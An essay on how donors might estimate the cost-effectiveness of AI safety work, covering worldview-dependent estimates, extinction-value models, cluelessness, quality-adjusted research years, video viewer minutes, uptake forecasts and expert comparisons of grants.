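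For agendas A and B, the evaluator would publish the first two columns of the table and leave h to the reader. Donors who disagree about how hard alignment is could then use the same analysis. The analysis would also stay useful longer, because a donor who changed their mind about h would only have to redo the average.

The evaluator would still have to guess the four values, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If A is worth 1 unit in the hard case instead of 2, the donor should choose it only when h is above 54%. If A is worth 4 units, the threshold falls to 16%. An error of a factor of two is small in this field, so the conditional estimates could easily mislead even a donor who was sure about h.

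The number of estimates also grows quickly. Five yes-or-no assumptions give 32 worldviews, and evaluating 50 organisations under each would take 1,600 estimates. Clustering reduces the work, but people in the same cluster may still disagree about something that changes the ranking.

Differences in values are harder to handle than differences in predictions. A donor can put a probability on alignment being hard and average the results. But an AI project may be worth a million times as much under a worldview that counts trillions of future people as under one that counts only living people. If the donor averages these figures, the first view accounts for almost all of the result, even at a weight of 1%. The donor could instead give each worldview a share of the budget, but the conditional estimates would not help the donor choose the shares.

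### If other civilisations would take humanity's place

*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* examines an unusual assumption, the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that changes several rankings. Under this hypothesis, little value would be lost if humanity never spread through space, because alien civilisations would eventually use most of the same resources and do about as much good with them. The post estimates that aliens would recover 84% of the resources and create 90% as much value from each unit as humanity would. Multiplying these gives about 75%, so the extinction of intelligent life on Earth would destroy only about a quarter as much value as it would if there were no aliens.

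The model values the outcome as

U = S × A + (1 − S) × C.

S is the chance that a civilisation from Earth spreads through space, and A is the chance that it is aligned if it does. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. C is the value of what aliens would do with the resources if nothing from Earth took them. The post sets C at 75% of A's starting value and holds it fixed, since humanity's choices do not affect how well distant aliens behave. Raising S adds value at the rate A − C. If A starts at two thirds, C is 0.5 and the rate is 0.17, compared with 0.67 if C were zero.

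The table compares four idealised interventions. Humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI in the optimistic scenario and a 1% chance in the pessimistic one. In both, a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of spreading through space. The model assumes that effort moves a probability near 50% more easily than one near 0% or 100%. Each column gives the interventions' values as percentages of the best one's value.

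| Intervention | Optimistic, no aliens | Optimistic, hypothesis 75% correct | Pessimistic, no aliens | Pessimistic, hypothesis 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the civilisation that spreads more likely to be aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Divide effort equally between that and survival | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |
| Prevent extinction from nuclear and biological weapons | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
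| Stop a misaligned AI from spreading ("Plan B") | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |

The best intervention stays the same, but Plan B overtakes the prevention of nuclear and biological extinction in both scenarios. A misaligned AI that conquers space does extra harm only if there are aliens, because it takes resources from civilisations that might have used them well. The second row is how the post describes the AI safety community's current work. Plan B is worth nearly as much as this work in the optimistic scenario but only about a third as much in the pessimistic one, so whether the two are competitive depends on how likely alignment is.

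A donor who believed this hypothesis would reallocate a substantial amount of money. By the post's count, Open Philanthropy's spending on biosecurity in 2024 was about 22% of its spending on AI risk, and the hypothesis would cut the long-term value of preventing extinction by three quarters. It would also cast some doubt on AI control, which aims to stop an AI that is already misaligned from doing damage. An early, weak AI might destroy humanity and then fail to survive, leaving the resources to aliens, while a later, more capable AI might take them. According to the post, it is possible but unlikely that this would make AI control harmful overall.

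Its inputs are extremely speculative. The 84% relies on a view in decision theory that a person's choice also settles what their exact copies elsewhere will choose. The post's 80% interval for the value aliens create per unit of resources runs from a quarter of humanity's to twice humanity's. At the top of that interval, aliens would do 1.68 times as much good with the resources humanity left them as humanity would have done, so preventing extinction would be bad for the long-term future. The table's ranking therefore assumes one value from a wide range, and other values in that range would reverse part of the ranking.

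The result also applies only to impartial longtermists. When a commenter asked whether alignment would have to mean something other than alignment with human values, the reply was that an impartial view gives alien values the same standing as human ones. People who especially value human art or human descendants would consider human extinction a much greater loss than an impartial longtermist would. A pandemic that caused extinction would also kill eight billion people, regardless of what happened in space afterwards.

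### High risk in every century

David Thorstad, a philosopher, gives another reason to value survival less. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, a catastrophe averted now will probably happen later anyway. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the world is then

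V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is four times the value of one century. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand times.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, which raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If v is the value of one century, surviving is worth v/r, which counts this century and all those that may follow. Multiplying the two gives fv. Because r cancels, a 10% cut is worth a tenth of the value of one century whether the risk was 20% or 2%. This surprises people who expect work on existential risk to matter more when the risk is high.

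The result is even less favorable for donors who measure risk reduction in basis points. A reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0001v/r, so it is worth one hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%. At 20%, survival is worth only five times as much as this century alone, even counting all future centuries.

The assumed existential risk per century, r, doesn't affect the ranking of two AI safety agendas if both lower only this century's risk, but it can if one has a lasting effect. Under Thorstad's formulas, where v is the value of one century, a project that cuts the risk by 1% in every century is worth about 0.05v when r is 20%, half as much as one that cuts it by 10% in this century alone. When r is 2%, the lasting project is worth about 0.5v, five times as much as the other. The lasting project is therefore the better choice only if r is low.

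The usual answer to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a dangerous period. The value of a cut this century then becomes

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f × V(safe),

where N is the number of dangerous centuries and V(safe) is the value of the future after them. The first term is always less than one century. The second can be enormous, but only if N is small and the later risk is tiny. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%.

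| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's later version, *High risk, low reward*, compares these cases to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, it makes sense to give up a lot to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

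Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that this model makes consumption the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. The result also requires societies to spend optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for safety. He also doesn't expect settling other planets to reduce the risk much. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

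Bostrom and others have suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one actor in charge of managing the remaining risks. This is the reply that matters most to AI safety donors, but Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote, saying the question is too large for a paper. If the suggestion is right and AI arrives this century, N is 1, and with a later risk of 0.01% the 10% cut is worth about 200 centuries.

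A donor also doesn't have to be convinced of the time of perils hypothesis to act on it. Suppose they give a 1% chance to the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise accept Thorstad's constant 20%. The expected value of the cut is then 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, 17 times the value in Thorstad's simple model. To keep the value near 0.1v, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very improbable. His objections to the known arguments for it make it less likely, but they don't show that it is that improbable.

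### Valuing prevention as a government would

Some economists and philosophers avoid all these disputes about the distant future by counting only the people a government already serves. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should do this when they address governments. They argue that if preventing extinction has overwhelming value, a state should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy could keep such a policy. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

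"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. It combines Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. It then proposes a set of US government programmes, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The paper estimates that together these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

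| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting later generations or the rest of the world. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values throughout. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

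"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that a $400 billion set of programmes would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, but this is still a judgement. To support it, the paper asks readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claims that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the paper's cautious figures, the programmes break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which is easy to believe of $400 billion. The paper's best guess of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is harder to believe. Both estimates cover the whole set of programmes, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so a donor can't use them to work out what AI research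 achieves, let alone a single research agenda.

This method also ranks programmes differently from how a philanthropist would. If the programmes reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $80,000. That is cheap for a government that values a citizen's life at millions of dollars, but it is about 20 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets in Congo. Refuges that would help civilisation recover from a disaster do poorly in cost-benefit analysis because they do little for people alive now, though for a longtermist they might be among the best things to build. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

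In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP each year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His economic model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

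The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth per person. If two decades of spending removed only a twentieth of it, the benefit would be $5,000 per person, and the 5% of GDP a year would fall to 0.25%. Jones therefore makes his result depend on how effective the spending is. Jones can leave out the value of the far future, as can Shulman and Thornley, but like everyone else they need to know how much risk the money would remove.

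### When probabilities are only ranges

So far, the donor has had a definite probability for each assumption, but some philosophers deny that anyone has such probabilities for the long-run effects of their actions. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action changes who is later born, so its effects over the centuries may be far larger than the ones anyone foresees.

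A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out, since sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a Hitler as to produce one. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this for some cases, but not when there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. An example is Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether tighter AI regulation would raise or lower the risk.

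Someone in this position may have only a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that alignment is hard between 20% and 50% but cannot narrow it further. At 20%, agenda B is better than agenda A by 0.72 to 0.48, and at 50%, A is better by 1.05 to 0.60. The donor therefore has no overall ranking of the two. This is different from a tie, which a small bonus to either agenda would break. If A became 10% more valuable in both cases, it would still be worse than B at 20% and better at 50%.

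Under one rule for such cases, called maximality, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The rule allows both A and B, but it would exclude a third agenda worth 0.3 whether alignment is hard or easy, since A is worth at least 0.48 throughout the range. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) shows that if a donor's ranges for long-run effects are wide enough, the rule doesn't require them to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

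Anthony DiGiovanni extended the problem in a 2025 series of essays on unawareness. He argues that people have not even thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and have only a vague idea of others. In 1990, a donor could not have put a range on the effects of RLHF because nobody had thought of it. DiGiovanni concludes that the expected difference between two strategies should usually be a range that includes both positive and negative values, in which case impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to choose one over the other. The problem remains even when V cancels out of a comparison, because a donor who doesn't know how large V is can rank a three-point reduction above a one-point reduction only if they are sure that V is positive.

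Adam Elga argues against probability ranges altogether in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone thinks the chance of an event is between 10% and 80%, and is offered two bets in a row. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so maximality seems to allow the person to refuse both. Elga thinks no rational person would do that. His critics can answer that a person should plan for the two bets together. That works when the bets are known in advance, but donors rarely know what they will have to decide next.

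Longtermists can also reply that extinction is easier to reason about than most distant effects, because it is permanent, while the influence of an ordinary action may fade or reverse. A donor who is confident that the future is good therefore has a reason to prevent extinction. This is a strong argument for the goal of preventing extinction but a weaker one for particular projects, because the donor still has to know that a grant lowers the risk, and the dispute over RLHF shows how hard that can be.

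Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, propose a different approach in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). Roughly, a donor sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides by the rest. A donor to bed nets can still count the tens of thousands of children who would otherwise die within a few years. An AI safety grant is harder to justify this way, because a donor may be just as unsure whether it helps people alive today as whether it helps their descendants.

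## Measuring a nearer result instead

A donor who cannot estimate how much a grant lowers existential risk can estimate a nearer result, such as how many researchers the grant trains or how many people watch a video it pays for. GiveWell could reasonably judge a bed net campaign by the number of nets it delivers, because trials have shown how much a net lowers a child's risk of dying. Nobody has run such a trial for AI safety, so a donor who counts researchers or viewers still has to estimate how much one more researcher, or one more minute of viewing, lowers existential risk.

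### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that does research and tries to bring more people into the field, commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose between programmes for students and professionals. Estimating each programme's effect on existential risk would have required strong assumptions about what good research achieves, so the modellers measured a nearer result, quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

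One QARY is a year of full-time research (2,000 hours) that a scientist of average ability in machine learning does now, at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling a model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the weights for other cases. An hour of a professor's work counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's work counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, counts ten times as much as research on robustness. Research that CAIS thinks has little to do with safety counts for nothing. For one participant,

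QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt,

where the integral runs over the next 60 years. Here s is the weight for the person's role and a is their ability relative to the average. The other factors can change over time: h is the share of a full-time year spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount on later research, and k the chance that the person still works in AI. A programme's benefit is the total for its participants minus what the total would have been without it.

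Suppose a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who become scientists would work for 58 years, on robustness if they attended the programme and on something irrelevant if they didn't. Ignoring discounting and dropout, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

A QARY can be very different from a year of someone's work. To compare with the programmes, the modellers imagined paying a scientist $500,000 to research trojans for a year. They assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability and gave the topic a weight of ten, so the year comes to 84 QARYs after smaller adjustments.

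| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
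| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, but Atlas's budget would have paid for about 1,700 socials, more than there are suitable conferences. The model also leaves out Atlas's aims besides technical safety research. The modellers had not discussed the inputs with Atlas's key organisers, and they call their assumptions "first-pass guesses", most of them made after a moment's thought.

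This weighting changed the gaps between the four student programmes but not their order, which a donor could have found by counting participants per dollar. When the model included only costs and the number of participants, the stipends came first with 560 QARYs per million dollars, followed by the student group with 520, MLSS with 190 and Atlas with 15.

### What later research is worth

The modellers treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. They argue that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early have more influence. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They also find a 30% discount plausible, and shorter timelines would be another reason for a high discount.

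At a 20% annual discount rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now (1/0.8⁸). Eight years is roughly how long someone starting their third year of college would take to finish a doctorate. The 58-year careers in the example are then worth about three years of research today, and the programme's result falls from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 3.

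Other people think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist now. If research became 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today would be worth as much as 0.23 years of research done eight years from now (1/1.2⁸). Switching from the first assumption to this one makes the student's future research about 26 times as valuable. The difference matters most when a donor compares students with professionals, who can do their research now. If later research is worth enough more than present research, the undergraduate stipends rank above all the other programmes.

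The weight for relevance is a bigger problem for a donor who wants to compare research agendas. CAIS's models include a hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to gaining power. It is the same as the Trojan Detection Challenge except that it has $15,000 less prize money and a topic CAIS considers more relevant, and it produces an estimated 490 QARYs instead of 26. Smaller prizes would hardly attract more research, so nearly all of this 19-fold difference comes from CAIS's opinion that one topic matters more than the other. The modellers therefore had to make the comparison the donor wanted before they could run the model. They could have based the weights on experts' ratings of research areas, but those ratings would also have been opinions.

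Work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders has no value in QARYs, so the campaign against the state AI moratorium would score zero. The modellers suggest that a donor could set a fixed rate for trading QARYs against other goods, but the donor would have to guess that rate too.

### Minutes of attention

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compared ten video channels, a week after Trazzi asked for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety work. Abramovitch and Chen started with videos because the data were easy to get. Chen runs Manifund, and he wrote in Manifund's edition of the analysis that some of Manifund's most popular projects had been AI safety videos and that Manifund might do more of them.

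Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, with a random person counting as 1. Qf is how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted their income from advertising and sponsors. Where creators had not sent him their data, he assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

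Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Creators who earned money from their videos did best, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. A dollar would buy about 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube advertisements, or 10 minutes if the donor paid people the world's average wage to watch. So if attention is worth buying, these channels seem to be a cheap way to buy it.

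Trazzi, who makes videos, objected to both the data and the weights for his own channels. The table shows the results for his TikTok clips under each set of numbers. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined quality weight of 0.1, and Trazzi gave them 1.0.

| Data | Minutes per dollar | With a weight of 0.1 | With a weight of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's viewing data, Abramovitch's method for costs | 160 | 16 | 160 |
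| Trazzi's viewing data and costs | 389 | 39 | 389 |

Trazzi's records could correct the viewing time. The costs differed because Trazzi counted four weeks of grant-paid work, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip. Abramovitch argued that creators could otherwise look cost-effective by not paying themselves for a while, which seems right. No record can settle the tenfold disagreement about quality. Trazzi pointed out that one of his most popular videos was an interview with Miles, whose own channel was weighted 60 times as heavily as Trazzi's YouTube channel. Abramovitch replied that he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone had mentioned Miles first.

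Miles also disputed the figures for his own channel. Abramovitch had estimated his costs at $1 million over ten years, but Miles could trace only about $300,000 in grants. Including his appearances on the channel Computerphile would also roughly quadruple his viewing time. Miles calculated that the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. But Abramovitch meant the $1 million to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere. Other people run Computerphile, so an estimate that includes its viewers should also include its costs.

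Michael Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of viewing time. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for the next channel. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. He thought the value of extra minutes declines only slightly, and said he would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes.

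One reader compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets distributed, since both are useful only because of what follows. Trazzi later gave an example in which the video with fewer views led to more action. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and a much larger channel got about 18 times as many views but, as far as Trazzi knew, led to far fewer emails. He didn't want to judge videos by emails alone, because a video may also be the first step in a career change that takes years.

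Some people have tried to measure what viewers learn. Replying to the analysis, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes media coverage of these risks, reported that an average of 22% of people in its audience surveys had lastingly changed their minds. A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to hold eight viewing sessions with ten people each and compare YouTube's figures with how well the participants understood the videos. Such a study could improve the quality weights, but it would not show whether people who understand the argument act on it.

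Mox, a community space where Chen had suggested hosting a fellowship for video makers, was already using the estimate. It advertised a fellowship for 20 people on the grounds that each dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes. The figure describes existing channels, some of them very successful. New creators may do much worse, and the ranking left out people who had tried and given up. Abramovitch himself had warned that he was measuring average cost-effectiveness, when donors probably need the marginal figure.

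### Forecasts of uptake

In August 2026, the company FutureSearch used its AI forecasting tool to estimate what donations would achieve for 18 AI safety proposals. The employee who published the results disclosed that he worked for the company, which sells access to the tool. His method, which he calls decision forecasting, compares the chance of an outcome with and without a donation. An ordinary forecast can mislead a donor because a donation is also evidence that somebody looked at the project and liked it.

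For each proposal, FutureSearch asked whether named outside organisations or people would take a costly, publicly documented step based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. It excluded projects that did not suit this question, including Mox. The tool then forecast the chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of the request, or all of it. Other donors might still contribute if this one gave nothing. Three of the proposals show how much the outcomes differ:

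| Proposal | Outcome | Full request | Chance with nothing, part, all | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39%, 54%, 70% | $32,000 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government safety institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21%, 25%, 31% | $196,000 |
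| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two results from its projects | $50,000 | 16%, 20%, 26% | $5,000 |

FutureSearch sorted its list by the gain in percentage points, which puts ControlAI first of the 18. Dividing that gain by cost puts the camp well ahead of ControlAI. Neither order shows which donation does the most good. Transluce is a better donation than the camp if having two AI companies or institutes use its tools is worth more than 39 times as much as having two organisations adopt the camp's results. Partly for this reason, FutureSearch warned that its order did not imply worthiness.

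The gain also depends on where FutureSearch set the threshold for success. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the threshold was two official government proceedings citing journalism that the centre supported, which was likely even without the donation. The chance of success was 78% without the $171,000 requested and 81% with it, a gain of only three points. With a threshold of ten proceedings, the same money might have made a larger difference.

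Forecasts for different funding amounts are more useful within a single proposal. ControlAI's first $250,000 buys 15 points at about $17,000 each, while the remaining $750,000 buys 16 points at about $47,000 each. A donor who cares about this outcome has a reason to give only the smaller sum and give the rest elsewhere. Transluce's first $500,000 buys only four points, so an error of one or two points would change the cost per point a lot.

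At the end of 2028, anyone will be able to check whether these outcomes happened, which isn't possible for most estimates in this field. But each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see how it would have done with a different amount. A good record on many such forecasts would make the tool more credible, but it wouldn't test the predicted differences in outcomes between funding levels, and those differences are what the donor is paying for.

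### The cost of a new researcher

In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research also made an older kind of estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts people interested in the field into project teams for a short period. They estimated that the camp spends about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher it produces. Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment and could comment on it before publication, but Holton did the investigation independently.

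He looked up 101 people from three earlier online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it made no difference to anyone who did not respond, the share falls to 1.6% of participants.

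Holton settled on a share of 5% to 10% of participants and assumed 100 participants a year. With an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost per researcher is between $6,000 and $60,000. The summary's range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle cases. If the share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21%, the cost could range from about $3,000 to $190,000. A comparison with similar applicants who did not attend would have narrowed this range, because many applicants to such a camp are already on their way into the field.

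A reply on behalf of MATS, a more selective programme that gives new researchers a mentor, objected to counting only people who would otherwise never have joined the field. MATS believes much of its value lies in helping people become competent sooner. Some researchers had also attended both programmes, so each programme could take credit for the same person. And if the field is short of mentors rather than money, someone recruited cheaply may still need an expensive programme before they can do useful work.

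Holton also tried to convert his result into QARYs. He first assumed that each recruit would contribute ten, which at $30,000 per recruit gives 333 per million dollars, about as many as CAIS's undergraduate stipends. A reader pointed out that at a discount rate of 20% a year, even an endless career is worth only five years. Holton then applied this discount and assumed that half the recruits would become engineers, whose work he did not count. His estimate fell to about 75 per million dollars, and he noted that a three-year delay before the recruits started would halve it.

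In July 2026 the camp was asking for $50,000 towards its twelfth edition. Since 2024, the value of a recruit may have changed more than the cost of recruiting one. Claude agents have now outscored human researchers' proposals on alignment problems that have good benchmarks, so a donor has to judge what a beginner can still add.

### The exchange rate

An estimator who uses a nearer measure splits the effect of a dollar into two factors:

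risk reduction per dollar = units per dollar × risk reduction per unit

The units may be QARYs, minutes, researchers or uptake by outside organisations, and an estimator can usually count them or at least check a guess about them. The second factor is the exchange rate. If its highest plausible value is 100 times its lowest, the same is true of the project's value, even if the count is exact.

At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, a project is worth funding if spending $100 million at its estimated cost per unit would lower existential risk by at least one basis point. The table shows what $100 million would buy from each project. Nobody could spend that much on these projects at a constant cost per unit, but the calculation puts them on the same scale.

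| Project | What $100 million would buy |
|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 470 QARYs |
| Undergraduate stipends | 34,000 QARYs |
| Good YouTube channels | 15–30 billion quality-adjusted minutes |
| AI Safety Camp | 3,300–8,300 new researchers |
| Transluce | About five more outcomes like the one in the forecast |

Adding 3,300 safety researchers would plausibly lower the risk by a basis point, provided that their work does more good than harm. It is much harder to say whether they would lower it more than 15 billion minutes of viewing would, and the counts of researchers and minutes don't help with that comparison.

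When two projects produce nearly the same thing, a donor can compare them without knowing how much that thing is worth. If two courses recruit similar students and teach similar subjects, a donor can reasonably choose the one that produces more researchers per dollar. This comparison doesn't work if one course trains people in interpretability and the other trains them to write legislation. A donor who funds only projects with easily counted results will also tend to neglect policy work.

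A survey can sometimes be used to estimate how one nearer measure converts into another. If Miles's videos cost $1 million, as Abramovitch estimated, they would need to have brought in between 33 and 83 researchers who would not otherwise have joined to match the camp's cost per researcher. Three of the people Abramovitch spoke to said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. A larger survey of the field could roughly estimate whether the videos brought in enough researchers, but it could not measure how much those researchers lower the risk.

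## Asking experts for comparisons and ratings

A donor choosing between a channel's viewer minutes and a camp's new researchers can ask experts how many times more valuable one is than the other. Their answer is a relative value, which expresses one project's worth as a multiple of another's rather than in an absolute unit such as lives or basis points. An expert may be able to give this ratio without knowing how much either project lowers existential risk.

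Relative values may also remain valid longer than absolute ones. If a donor switches from measuring value in years of life to measuring it in fractions of humanity's future, every absolute estimate changes, but the ratio between two similar projects may stay about the same.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

Suppose an expert says that project A is worth twice as much as B, that B is worth five times as much as C, and that A is worth 80 times as much as C. Consistent answers would satisfy

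A/B × B/C = A/C.

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 80, so no set of values for the three projects fits all three answers. One way to get a scale is to treat the answers as equally reliable and spread the error evenly. Because the answers are ratios, this means multiplying or dividing each by the same factor. The answers disagree by a factor of eight, so that factor is the cube root of eight, which is two.

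| Comparison | Expert's answer | Adjusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 2 | 4 |
| B/C | 5 | 10 |
| A/C | 80 | 40 |

The adjusted answers are consistent, since 4 × 10 = 40. If C is worth 1, then B is worth 10 and A is worth 40, or 78% of the total. For a larger set of projects, an estimator can get the same kind of compromise by scoring each project as the geometric mean of its ratios to all the projects, including a ratio of 1 to itself. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

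Averaging contradictory answers can still give a badly wrong result. If the expert typed 80 but meant 8, A is worth only about nine times as much as C. Showing the expert the contradiction and asking again is therefore better than averaging. An expert can put nine projects on one scale with only eight comparisons, but then no answers can contradict each other, so this check can't catch mistakes. Comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons.

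### Six researchers and nine grants

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of pieces of research. He chose them partly because he expected people like them to influence several million dollars of grants. He then asked six people to do the same for the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, including the one to GovAI.

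The participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and about Open Philanthropy's grants. He asked for each grant's counterfactual value in hindsight. Participants gave 90% intervals, such as "5 to 20 times as valuable", and used two methods:

- In an app, they compared grants in pairs, and the app extracted a scale from their answers.
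- In a tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. One participant guessed that such a year lowers existential risk by 0.03%, which would convert the whole tree into absolute units.

Sempere found that the same person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases. When two intervals do not overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. Someone whose 90% intervals had a 90% chance of being right would therefore produce such a pair at most 20% of the time, but these researchers did so 42% of the time. Their intervals must have been too narrow, whatever the grants were worth. Many spanned only a factor of ten, perhaps because some participants were estimating a grant's expected value and others its actual value.

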